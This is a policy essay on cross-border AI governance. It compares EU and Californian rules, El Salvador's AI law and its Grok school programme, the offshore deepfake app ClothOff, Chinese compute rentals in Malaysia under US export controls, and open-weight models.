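California's SB 53 does not duplicate the EU rules. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, who found that the law's categories "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in EU law. A developer might therefore have to report an incident under one law but not the other. Gomez and others also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine small, related incidents into one warning. If ten clinics each saw one odd case, both systems would miss the pattern, and neither law requires anyone to notify the countries where those clinics are.

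SB 53 also makes it harder to credit the EU with protecting anyone abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks before either set of rules applied. Prović concludes that the Code was designed less to export new rules than to give legal weight to existing norms. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, similarly argues that the AI Act's influence abroad is better understood as governments trying different methods and learning from one another. If the shopkeeper in Lagos has a well-tested model, the causes may include European law, Californian law and the developer's own fear of a disaster.

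### What 2,973 companies disclosed

The most widely reported evidence that the AI Act changes behaviour abroad comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on the AI policies of 2,973 companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation regards this as a significant but "not yet broad-based" Brussels effect.

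Only 13% of the companies have any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cite the Act. Of these roughly 205 companies, 47%, or about 96, are based outside the EU. They make up roughly 3% of the whole sample.

These 96 companies also do not represent the world. Just under 40% are from North America (35% from the United States alone), about 24% are from non-EU European countries such as Britain and Switzerland, and apparently 28% are from Asia. That would leave about eight companies for Africa, Latin America and Oceania together, so the data would include few cases such as a Nigerian bank changing its loan software because of the Act.

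A company based outside the EU may still have to follow the Act. Hajdari's article first says that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act binds any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. An American company with German customers may cite the Act because it has to comply. Whether the Act protects users elsewhere depends on whether such a company treats customers in Nigeria or Peru the same way, and the reported data doesn't cover this.

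A company's citation of the Act could accompany a real change in a product, or a lawyer could have added it to reassure investors. Companies that cite the Act tend to have a clear AI plan and board oversight, and among them the non-EU companies do better on this than the EU ones. But companies that write about foreign law in their reports are probably larger and better organised to begin with. Only 12.4% of all the companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, a check that might help a trader whom a loan program has wrongly rejected.

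Finally, the data mostly concerns companies that use AI in their own business, while the Code applies to the few that develop the models. Hajdari mentions that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the Code to keep access to the European market. This is better evidence of European influence, but it doesn't show what these companies do elsewhere.

### Models that not everyone gets

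Instead of releasing one version worldwide or a separate one for the strict market, developers can stay out of that market, at least for a while. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, to users in about 180 countries, but EU users had to wait until July while Google dealt with questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models, released in September 2024, does not let people or companies based in the EU build with them. Both cases predate the Code, but in each the company withheld the product from Europeans, at least at first, while a user in Nigeria could get it without whatever protection European rules might have added.

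In 2026 the American government began to influence who gets the best models. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that Anthropic's first list of organisations with access to Claude Mythos, released in April, included none outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to widen access, the government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI also limited the release of a cybersecurity model. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic, the government used its export-control powers and in effect cut off other countries from Claude Fable 5. The cutoff seems not to have lasted, since Anthropic offers Fable 5's successor to the general public.

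These restrictions kept powerful tools from some criminals, but also from organisations that could have used them for defence. According to Leicht, a handful of American companies had about two months' head start with the most capable model and used it to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. A hospital in Nairobi faces many of the same attackers, but it got no head start, and European rules could not give it one.

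Evidence on ordinary safeguards is much more limited. The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic publish base their limits on what a model can do, not on where its user lives. This supports Iradukunda on catastrophic risks, but a published policy is weaker evidence than a test of the product.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by putting the same few hundred dangerous or abusive requests to each major chatbot from Lagos and from Lisbon, using ordinary local accounts, and comparing how often it refuses in each city. They should repeat the requests in Yoruba and Portuguese, because language could easily matter more than location.

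### Protection in Lagos and in Lisbon

This table assumes that both shopkeepers use a chatbot built on a frontier model whose developer has signed the Code.

| Protection | In Lisbon | In Lagos |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the four compulsory risks | Before the model's release in Europe | The same tests, unless the model arrives in Nigeria first |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Almost certainly, though they may work less well in Yoruba |
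| Filters around the model | Yes, where EU rules call for them | Only if the developer leaves them on |
| Security against theft of the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Can read it | Can read it |
| Detailed report on the model's risks | The AI Office receives it | No Nigerian authority receives it |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and national authorities receive them | No Nigerian authority has a right to them |
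| Notice of talking to an AI | A legal duty since August 2026 | The developer's choice |
| Complaint under an AI law | To a national authority | None |
| Order to fix or withdraw the model | The AI Office can give one | Nobody can |
| Tests of everyday advice in the local language | The Code does not require them | The Code does not require them |

A shopkeeper in Lagos gets most of the protections a developer builds into a model, but very few of those that depend on a regulator. This matters more for ordinary harms than for the largest dangers. If the AI Office reduces the cyberattack risk from a model, everyone benefits, including people who have never used it. But if a chatbot gives bad advice about a rash, a shopkeeper in Lisbon can complain to a European regulator, while one in Lagos can try Nigeria's data-protection and consumer authorities, which have no rules on such advice.

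Users outside the EU cannot count on anyone having tested a model's advice in their own language. A developer that wants European customers has more commercial reason to check its model's Portuguese than its Yoruba or Hausa. The Code does not fill this gap because it was written to address catastrophes, so Nigeria would have to arrange such tests itself or persuade developers to run them.

Missing documents are easier to obtain, because a government can ask for them as a customer even if it cannot demand them as a regulator. Schwab and colleagues give the example of Japan, whose 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI specifies what evidence a supplier must produce, wherever it built the model. A Nigerian ministry buying chatbots could ask for the safety report that the developer sent to Brussels. The developer could refuse, but it would give up a sale to avoid sharing a document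 it has already written.

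## El Salvador offers AI developers a lighter regime

Some governments try to attract AI developers instead of demanding more from them. El Salvador, a country of about six million people, passed a law for this purpose in February 2025. According to *El Salvador Unveils New Law to Shape AI Development* (El Salvador in English, 2025), the economy minister had submitted the bill only 20 days earlier. That December, the government agreed with xAI to bring the Grok chatbot into public schools. President Nayib Bukele presents such deals as a way for a small country to overtake richer ones.

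### What the law grants

El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa, 2025) creates a National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA) under the president's office. The president appoints its director for five years and can dismiss them for causes listed in the law. ANIA promotes AI and keeps a register of developers. It can report breaches to other regulators, but the law sets no fines.

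Developers who register and follow the technical rules that apply to them get several protections, each with conditions.

| Subject | What the law provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by third parties | No liability for developers or operators | They show reasonable efforts to meet standards of safety, ethics and operation |
| Use abroad | No liability for exported AI | They comply with Salvadoran export law and international agreements |
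| Experiments and sandboxes | No liability, even for errors | No commercial release and no direct interference with users' rights |
| Publicly available data | Authorities should avoid orders that limit its use for AI | Respect for intellectual property and privacy |
| Tax | Nothing | |
| Personal data | The data-protection law still applies | |

The exemption for misuse does not cover errors in ordinary use. A developer can invoke it if a fraudster uses its chatbot to swindle pensioners, but not if a pharmacy's chatbot recommends the wrong cream to a customer who asked an ordinary question. ANIA defines reasonable efforts as the proportionate, commercially viable measures a prudent company in the industry would take. This is close to the test in an ordinary negligence case, except that the developer has to prove it was careful.

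The exemption for use abroad is broader on paper but hard to rely on. A Salvadoran statute cannot stop a German court from hearing a German victim's claim. The exemption would help a developer mainly if victims sued in El Salvador, or perhaps if they asked a Salvadoran court to enforce a foreign judgment.

ANIA's detailed rules appeared in the official gazette on 25 August 2025, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología*, more than two months after the law's deadline. The rules, Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), require organisations to register if AI plays the main part in their important decisions, such as diagnosing patients, refusing loans, granting public benefits or grading pupils at scale. These organisations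 must assess the system's impact and test it for bias. They must also tell people when a system has decided against them without meaningful human review, and give them a way to contest the decision. Impact assessments are voluntary for companies in Peru, so El Salvador is stricter on this point.

Enforcement in El Salvador is much gentler. Companies can certify themselves, and ANIA checks that safeguards exist without testing them in detail. It cannot demand source code, model weights or raw training data. Companies normally get at least 60 days to correct a breach, and those in ANIA's sandbox, a supervised test programme, face no sanctions for twelve months. Safeguards on AI-generated content are optional.

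Providers of general-purpose models don't have to register just because others build on their models. For example, if a Salvadoran bank scores loans with a program built on OpenAI's model, the bank has to register but OpenAI does not.

### How others describe the law

In April 2026, Stacy Herbert, who directs El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office, called the country "the World's AI Sandbox" while promoting a conference there. *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (Global Voices, 2026) quotes the post, in which she contrasted El Salvador with a world that "builds regulatory walls around AI". However, ANIA's rules do place a few light requirements on Salvadoran banks and clinics.

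News reports have exaggerated the law too. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, lists the liability exemptions without their conditions and reports that the law takes precedence over data-protection law. By its own terms, the law takes precedence over other statutes, but Article 28 makes an exception for those on data protection and cybersecurity, and Article 22 requires AI developers to follow the data-protection law. Pearl Cohen's *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI* gives a more careful summary that mentions the condition of reasonable efforts.

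Data protection in El Salvador may still be weak. The government's 2024 data-protection bill dropped every article on security measures from an earlier version, according to El Salvador Now's *Government of El Salvador Omits Security Measures in Data Protection Law* (2024).

### Grok for a million pupils

On 11 December 2025 xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools over two years. The chatbot would tutor over a million students, adjusting to each one's pace. According to NDTV's *El Salvador to Use Musk's Grok in Public Education*, the country has more than 1.2 million public-school students, including those in kindergarten, so the plan would reach most of them. Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation".

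xAI's announcement is short on safeguards. It promises a focus on safety but mentions no age limits, content filters or tests that Grok would have to pass before children used it. It has no plan for evaluating the results, and it doesn't explain what xAI may do with pupils' conversations, although the company expects the project to produce new "datasets" for classrooms worldwide. Under the AI law, ownership in joint projects depends on the contract between the parties. The contract may deal with all of this, but the government doesn't seem to have published it.

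There was reason to ask for more, since Grok had appeared to praise Adolf Hitler in posts that xAI removed earlier that year (Associated Press, *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI*, 2025).

ANIA's rules might not cover the Grok tutor, since a chatbot that only explains fractions makes no decisions about pupils. If Grok also marked tests across the country, the education ministry, as the operator, would have to register it and assess its impact. ANIA, whose director is appointed by the president, would then have to check one of the president's favourite projects.

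The Grok image scandal began about three weeks after the announcement, and it seems to have changed nothing in El Salvador. Three countries without an AI law blocked the chatbot while El Salvador, which had one, was preparing to give Grok to schoolchildren. The Salvadoran law might have helped xAI if the company had registered, because xAI could have argued that users had misused the image tool, though it would still have had to show reasonable efforts to prevent the misuse.

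In late January Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers. It cited weak safeguards, frequent sexual and violent material, and poor identification of users under 18. X did not respond when Education Week (2026) asked about the findings. The assessment covered the public version of Grok. A school version could have stricter filters, but neither xAI nor the government appears to have described any.

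Martínez (2026) reports in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* that by August Musk was posting about "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that great news would follow in a week.

### Scores from 171 schools

In *The participating students achieved results* (Bukele, 2026), a post on X, the president wrote that pupils in 171 public schools with AI tutors had matched the averages of Sweden and Germany. The pupils had taken PISA for Schools, a test whose results can be compared with those of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds.

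Little of this can be due to the agreement with xAI. The programme started with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and the 171 schools had been using it for just over a year by September 2026, so they began before xAI signed. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that the programme uses Grok and tools from Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. It is unclear how many schools use Grok.

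The scores are also weak evidence about Salvadoran schools in general. The government tested 1,198 pupils, about seven per school. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports the national averages in the main PISA survey, though it swaps the mathematics and science scores. The correct figures are 346 points in mathematics (up three since 2022), 366 in reading (up two) and 385 in science (up 12), all far below Germany's and Sweden's.

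Bukele conceded much of this two days after the post. He acknowledged a selection effect, because the government had chosen schools that already had adequate buildings, internet connections, and staff and families willing to take part (Diario La Página, *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools*, 2026). He also accepted that the AI tutors were only one part of a package that includes teacher training and better connections (Carranza, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, 2026). Isolating the tutors' effect would require a different experimental design (El Salvador in English, 2026).

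The government could still run that experiment. More than 1,000 schools had joined by September, leaving roughly 4,000 still to join. The ministry could draw lots to decide which schools join next and compare them with those still waiting. It could also test the tutors separately by switching them on in only half of the new schools. Iceland is moving more cautiously. According to the National Education Policy Center, several hundred teachers there are trying out chatbots for tasks such as lesson planning, researchers at the University of Iceland will study the results, and pupils don't use the chatbots for now.

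Bukele expects the programme to reach every public school within 18 months of September 2026, about three months after xAI's two-year timeline ends. The current phase is meant to reach about 500,000 students, less than half the number xAI announced.

The strongest pressure for proper measurement may come from the World Bank (2026), which in March approved a $501 million loan for digital education in El Salvador. The loan runs until 2031, and payments depend partly on progress in learning. The bank's announcement doesn't mention Grok. The bank has praised the pilot's potential, but Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026) says the results do not yet apply to the whole school system.

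### Has the law drawn anyone?

Large technology companies work in El Salvador, but the best-known deals don't suggest that the AI law attracted them. Google agreed in 2023 to help digitise public services and opened an office there in 2024, before the law existed. xAI came after the law passed, as a supplier to the state, and its announcement doesn't mention the law or any plan to train models or build a data centre in the country.

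It is unclear how many developers have registered with ANIA, or whether any has moved staff, built a data centre or released a model in El Salvador because of the law. Even many registrations would be weak evidence that developers had relocated, since a foreign company can register by naming a representative, without opening a subsidiary.

El Salvador had already used a law to attract an industry. In 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. In 2025, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), legislators made its use voluntary, according to Global Voices. The experiment also raised doubts about the state's care with data. In 2021, business people, journalists and activists complained that Chivo Wallet, the government's bitcoin app, had used their personal data without permission.

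The AI law should be easier to keep than the bitcoin law because it demands little of ordinary people and poses no obvious threat to public finances. But developers who move to El Salvador for the exemptions in Article 19 could lose them quickly. A lender persuaded the country to give up the core of its flagship bitcoin law within four years. The legislature passed the AI law in 20 days and amended it within five months, mainly on ANIA's organisation and finances.

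### Why a small state might accept the risk

A small state has a reason to welcome risky AI work even if nobody there is reckless. Suppose a company wants to develop a powerful model with few safeguards, and no other country would allow it. Let G be what the host gains each year in wages and fees, H the harm the world can expect each year, and s the share of that harm that falls on the host. Looking only at its own interests, the host accepts if:

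G > s × H

The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Small state | Large economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hosting (G) | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm worldwide (H) | 400 | 400 |
| Share of harm at home (s) | 2% | 25% |
| Harm at home | 8 | 100 |
| Result for the host | +42 | −50 |
| Result for the world | −350 | −350 |

The company does the same damage whether it is based in a small economy or a large one, but only the large economy bears enough of that damage to turn the company away. An exemption for use abroad suits the small economy because the claims it gives up belong mostly to foreigners.

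The example leaves out the benefits that useful research brings to other countries. A small state may overlook these and undervalue good projects, just as it may underestimate the harm from bad ones. The example also leaves out penalties from other countries. If a lender or trading partner threatened a loss of 60 in response, the small state would refuse too, and the IMF's pressure over bitcoin shows that such threats can work on El Salvador.

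The example doesn't explain the schools agreement either, because if Grok teaches Salvadoran children badly, nearly all the harm stays in El Salvador. Timing is a better explanation. The government gets the publicity now, while weak teaching may take years to show up in test scores.

### A haven, a host or an advertisement

The government justifies its approach by citing growth, access to tutoring and legal certainty. The economy minister presented the bill as a way to speed up technological progress and economic growth, according to Dinero's *El Salvador will create the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. That could happen, but only if developers come and hire people.

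The argument about tutoring is stronger. A child in a village with too few teachers may gain a lot from a patient tutor, even an imperfect one. But the pilot began in schools that already had good internet connections, so the children with the most to gain will probably get the tutor last. Bukele answers that the state can install connections and train teachers everywhere, and the World Bank loan should help pay for this.

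A small company benefits somewhat from legal certainty. It can check in advance which uses require registration, and a certificate under a recognised international standard counts as evidence of compliance. Other Salvadoran laws reduce that certainty. El Salvador Now's *The Foreign Agents (and Investments) Law* (2025) points out that a 2025 law on foreign agents covers businesses as well as nonprofits, applies to foreign funding of any amount, and makes exemptions depend on officials' approval. An AI start-up with foreign investors might have to ask for an exemption.

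Critics worry most about what the government doesn't say. In *La IA en la educación salvadoreña*, Enríquez (2026) found little in official communication about AI in schools on data protection, evaluation, or how teachers would learn to use it. Enríquez also notes that Sweden, whose scores Bukele holds up as a benchmark, has been reconsidering how much technology it uses in classrooms. The essay predates the September test results and analyses the government's communication, not what happens in schools. The government has since published some results and admitted their limits, which partly answers the criticism about evaluation but not the one about data protection.

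Doctors raise similar objections about health care. With support from Google, the government runs DoctorSV, an app whose AI assistant looks for signs of chronic disease and orders laboratory tests before a doctor takes over. Iván Solano, president of the Medical College, objects to the app's priority over the rest of the health system, which reported more than 7,700 layoffs in 2025, though not to the app itself. Rafael Aguirre, a doctors' union leader, says the country has again become a "testing lab", as it was with bitcoin. However, a publication in The Lancet, a medical journal, called the programme a replicable model for places with few resources. Global Voices reports all these views.

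El Salvador gives foreign companies access to pupils and patients on a scale that few governments would approve so quickly. xAI's agreement is the best example. This access makes the country an attractive customer for AI companies, but not a deployment haven. The deals with Google and xAI don't show that either company came because the rules were weak.

El Salvador's AI law mainly serves to advertise the country to developers. Most countries have no AI law, so a developer that wants few duties can already find them without registering anywhere. A company that mainly wants to be hard to reach would probably prefer a country that doesn't keep a government register. The law's exemptions are also narrower than promoters suggest, and the most generous one, which covers use abroad, cannot bind foreign courts. This assessment would change if a developer trained a model in El Salvador, released it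 worldwide without the safeguards it would need elsewhere, and relied on Article 19 when victims sued.

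## Moving AI operators and computing offshore

No developer seems to have moved to El Salvador for its AI law, but other AI businesses do operate across borders. The company behind ClothOff, an app that makes fake nude images, is registered in the British Virgin Islands. Some of China's largest technology companies train models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Both look like moves to places with weak rules, but whether they are depends on what moved and why.

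An AI business has four parts that can be in different countries.

| What moves | Reasons unrelated to AI rules | What the move changes |
|---|---|---|
| The company's registration | Tax, secrecy about owners, cheap paperwork | Whom a victim can sue, and where |
| The computers | Electricity, land, price, supply of chips | Who can inspect the machines or switch them off |
| The product's release | Language, staffing, disputes over other laws | Who gets the product, and who meets its faults first |
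| The users | Privacy, access to blocked websites | Which version of the product they get |

Weak AI rules explain a move offshore only if the move would not have happened if both places had the same rules. An American company that builds in Malaysia because land is available there would have done so even if the two countries had the same AI rules.

Users are the easiest to move, since they only need a virtual private network. Weak rules matter here because if X blocks sexualised images only where they are illegal, people in those places have a reason to pretend to be somewhere else. But then the users choose the lax jurisdiction, and the developer may not want them to.

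### ClothOff

*Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued ClothOff's operator in federal court in October 2025. A classmate had used the app to make a fake image of her when she was 14. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, the complaint names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company, as the business behind the app and says two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, developed and run it. A Guardian investigation had already linked the siblings to ClothOff. No court seems to have ruled on these allegations.

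The victim's lawyers first sued over what the app's users did, partly to find out which images existed. That case went badly because the claims relied on child-pornography statutes and people refused to answer questions that might incriminate them. Suing the operator has been hard because a court will not normally rule against people who have not received the papers, and TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* describes even finding the defendants as a challenge.

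Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* reports that the suit seeks the deletion of all the fake images, a ban on using them to train AI, the removal of the tool from the internet, and compensation. An American judge could order all of this, but people in Minsk with no property in the United States would have little reason to comply.

ClothOff says its service cannot create sexual images of children and blocks attempts involving people who have not consented, but the lawsuit alleges otherwise. According to New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, the lawsuit claims that someone used the app in 2023 to make sexual images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17.

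ClothOff's protection does not come from the lack of an AI law. Shane Vogt, one of the victim's lawyers, told Indicator that some police forces had thought existing law did not cover images like those ClothOff makes, but that research had found viable claims under older federal statutes and grounds under product liability. An AI law in the British Virgin Islands might not have made much difference, since the operators could have registered in another territory that requires little information from companies.

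Registering in the British Virgin Islands doesn't by itself put a company out of reach. Some of the Worldcoin companies were registered there too, and a Kenyan judge still made them delete their data. But they had a local agent and lawyers and hoped to return to Kenya, while ClothOff sells over the internet and needs no office where its customers live. The siblings, who matter most, may simply live in Minsk and never have moved.

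Pressure on other companies has worked better than suing the operator. TechCrunch reports that the two main app stores removed ClothOff and that most social networks banned it, although people could still reach it on the web and through the messaging service Telegram. According to India Weekly, the suit also names Telegram as a nominal defendant, which usually means that the claimant included it so that the court's order would bind it, without accusing it of the main wrong.

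Payment and hosting companies would be the obvious next targets. An app that charges its users needs a payment processor, and a website needs a host and a domain name. Many of the firms that provide these services have offices in countries with working courts. There seems to be no public record that such firms have stopped serving ClothOff, so this approach is reasonable but unproven. If, as the complaint alleges, several similar services run on ClothOff's software, taking it down would disable them too.

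Other claimants have had trouble even identifying an operator. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies they could not name over fake images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The school is the only defendant with a known address, as Penda would be for a patient in Nairobi. San Francisco's city attorney has sued 16 websites that make such images, but it is unclear how many of their operators have had to answer the suit.

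A new law can do more against a company with a business to protect. Since 1 August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make sexualised images of people without their consent, with fines of up to $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). xAI sued to stop the law with the support of the US Justice Department, but a federal judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continues (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). xAI must now comply, pay fines or keep litigating. ClothOff can ignore Minnesota as it has ignored other authorities, so laws like this one improve the large services first and may not change the worst operators.

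### Chinese developers in Southeast Asian data centres

ClothOff's owners put a company out of reach. Alibaba and other Chinese developers moved their computing instead, and they did so openly.

Since 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced AI chips without a licence. A 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to chips for their subsidiaries in other countries, and American officials confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Alibaba therefore couldn't freely buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre of its own in Malaysia. But under the rules at the time, it could legally rent them if a compliant outside company owned and managed the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware.

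Chinese developers took advantage of this. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were among those training models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The practice had grown steadily since that April, when the United States restricted a chip Nvidia had designed for China. A data-centre operator in Singapore explained why in Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025): "You need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models."

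Nobody outside the companies knows how much they rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China owns less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, and that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's total by over 60%. A 60% increase would require renting only about 3% of American computing power, because 60% of 5% is 3%.

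Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that normally releases a major model every six months, expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI planned to release a new flagship in November but has not done so. Limited computing explains only part of that delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

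Malaysia has gained the most attention as a host. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has 117 data centres, and that data centres and cloud computing accounted for more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, at 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion).

Chinese demand for restricted chips explains only part of this boom. American companies are building there too, though no export rule stops them from using the same chips at home. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia, and predicts that land and power will determine how fast it grows. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) gives similar reasons for both American and Chinese companies, and adds the region's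 growing digital markets. Chinese companies also gain access to chips they cannot get in China, but Malaysia's AI rules are not a reason for either country's companies to build there.

### The rule of 19 November

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with an export control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two main changes for data centres abroad.

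Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals:

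12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is enough for a serious research group but far fewer than the tens of thousands developers use to train a frontier model. An operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several linked data centres, because the rule adds them together. The rule also covers a data centre that buys chips for a permitted purpose and later rents them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions.

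The second change requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department chose these countries because it sees a higher risk there that chips will end up with someone other than the customer.

It is now disputed whether the earlier rentals were all legal. Tom's Hardware and the Singapore operator had described the arrangement as lawful, but Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about data centres that already served Chinese companies.

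Governments in the region have mostly gone along with Washington. On 24 November, Malaysian time, the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms, three of them listed in Malaysia, citing a risk that they were diverting chips to unauthorised users. Smuggling chips is different from renting them, and authorities in Singapore and the United States are still investigating Megaspeed. The same day, Malaysia's trade ministry asked the national investment agency to tell data centres not to host or serve the seven firms. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the seven, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba. Singapore was more guarded about the licensing rule itself and was reviewing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore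 and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Malaysia had good reason to move quickly. The United States is its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with around 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule's official text, warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under American export law.

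It is too early to judge the effect on the industry. A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects relying on Chinese customers might struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian project expected that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. But the manager also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they needed in order to lock in the price, so some of that capacity was probably never going to be built anyway. The Business Times reported that renting an Nvidia B300, an advanced chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less a few weeks later. Lost Chinese demand may be one reason for the drop.

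### An export control, not a safety law

The rule that Chinese developers were avoiding has little to do with how AI behaves. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the American government aims to stop companies from getting around its existing restrictions and threatening national security. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, but not whether those customers test their models for dangerous abilities.

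Suppose a Chinese developer that has tested its model thoroughly and an American developer that has tested nothing each want 5,000 Nvidia chips in Johor. The Chinese developer's data centre needs a licence, while the American developer's can get the chips under the exemption if the sale is reported. A more dangerous model could therefore be easier to train there than a safer one, without any change in Malaysian law.

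The case is therefore poor evidence that weak AI rules attract AI. Alibaba would have wanted the chips even if Malaysia had adopted the EU's AI Act in full. If anything, the case shows how much one country's strict export controls on a valuable good can push activity into others.

The November rule also shows how much leverage the United States has over computing abroad. The EU has to threaten a developer's sales in Europe, but the United States can reach a data centre in Johor because nearly all the best AI chips depend on American technology. In principle, it could require safety tests as a condition of getting chips, which would bind developers in countries with no AI law. The November rule sets no such condition, and Malaysia would have no more say in one than it had in this rule.

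### Open models need no haven

Open-weight models don't need offshore hosting, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can download them and run a copy. The developer cannot then geoblock the copy, withdraw it or see how people use it. The download doesn't include filters that run on the developer's servers, and someone with modest technical skill can weaken the refusals trained into the model.

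Suppose a swindler in Toronto wants a chatbot that will write fraudulent messages in any language. Finding a company in a lax country to provide one would be slow and risky, but the swindler could download an open model and remove its safeguards without a company's help. The swindler and the computer would both be in Toronto, where Canadian police could make an arrest if they found the swindler. The strictness of the rules in El Salvador or Nigeria makes no difference to this. The developer's decision to publish the model sets the safety floor.

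Lawmakers have often regulated open models less strictly than closed ones. The EU's AI Act exempts developers that publish a general-purpose model under an open licence from some documentation duties, though not for models with systemic risk. The United States planned to control exports of model weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced that plan, and the November rule formally removed it. An open developer in Paris or San Francisco therefore has little reason to move to a jurisdiction with looser rules.

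Model size sets a practical limit. Z.AI built its newest model, GLM-5.4, on one with 750 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), which take up 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Few individuals own a machine that can run a model this large well, so most users would have to rent one. A company that rents out computers can refuse a customer, and a government can order it to. Smaller models avoid this check. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that adoption of open models that need less computing grew as American export controls tightened.

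### The warnings

*Offshore*, an essay by Nussbaum (2023) in the legal publication Lawfare, compares moving AI offshore to money laundering and to ship registration. In its main example, a firm wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda runs the software under licence from an Irish firm. The training data comes from a country with weak privacy law, the data centre is in Brazil and the profits end up in Guernsey. Shipowners similarly register their ships in Panama or Liberia to escape costly safety and labour rules.

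ClothOff closely matches the part of the example about shell companies. App stores have hurt it more than any court has, which supports Nussbaum's prediction that private firms would have to do much of the policing, as banks do against money laundering. The rest of the example has not appeared in practice, and the data centre in Brazil would now need an American licence for its chips unless the customer were American.

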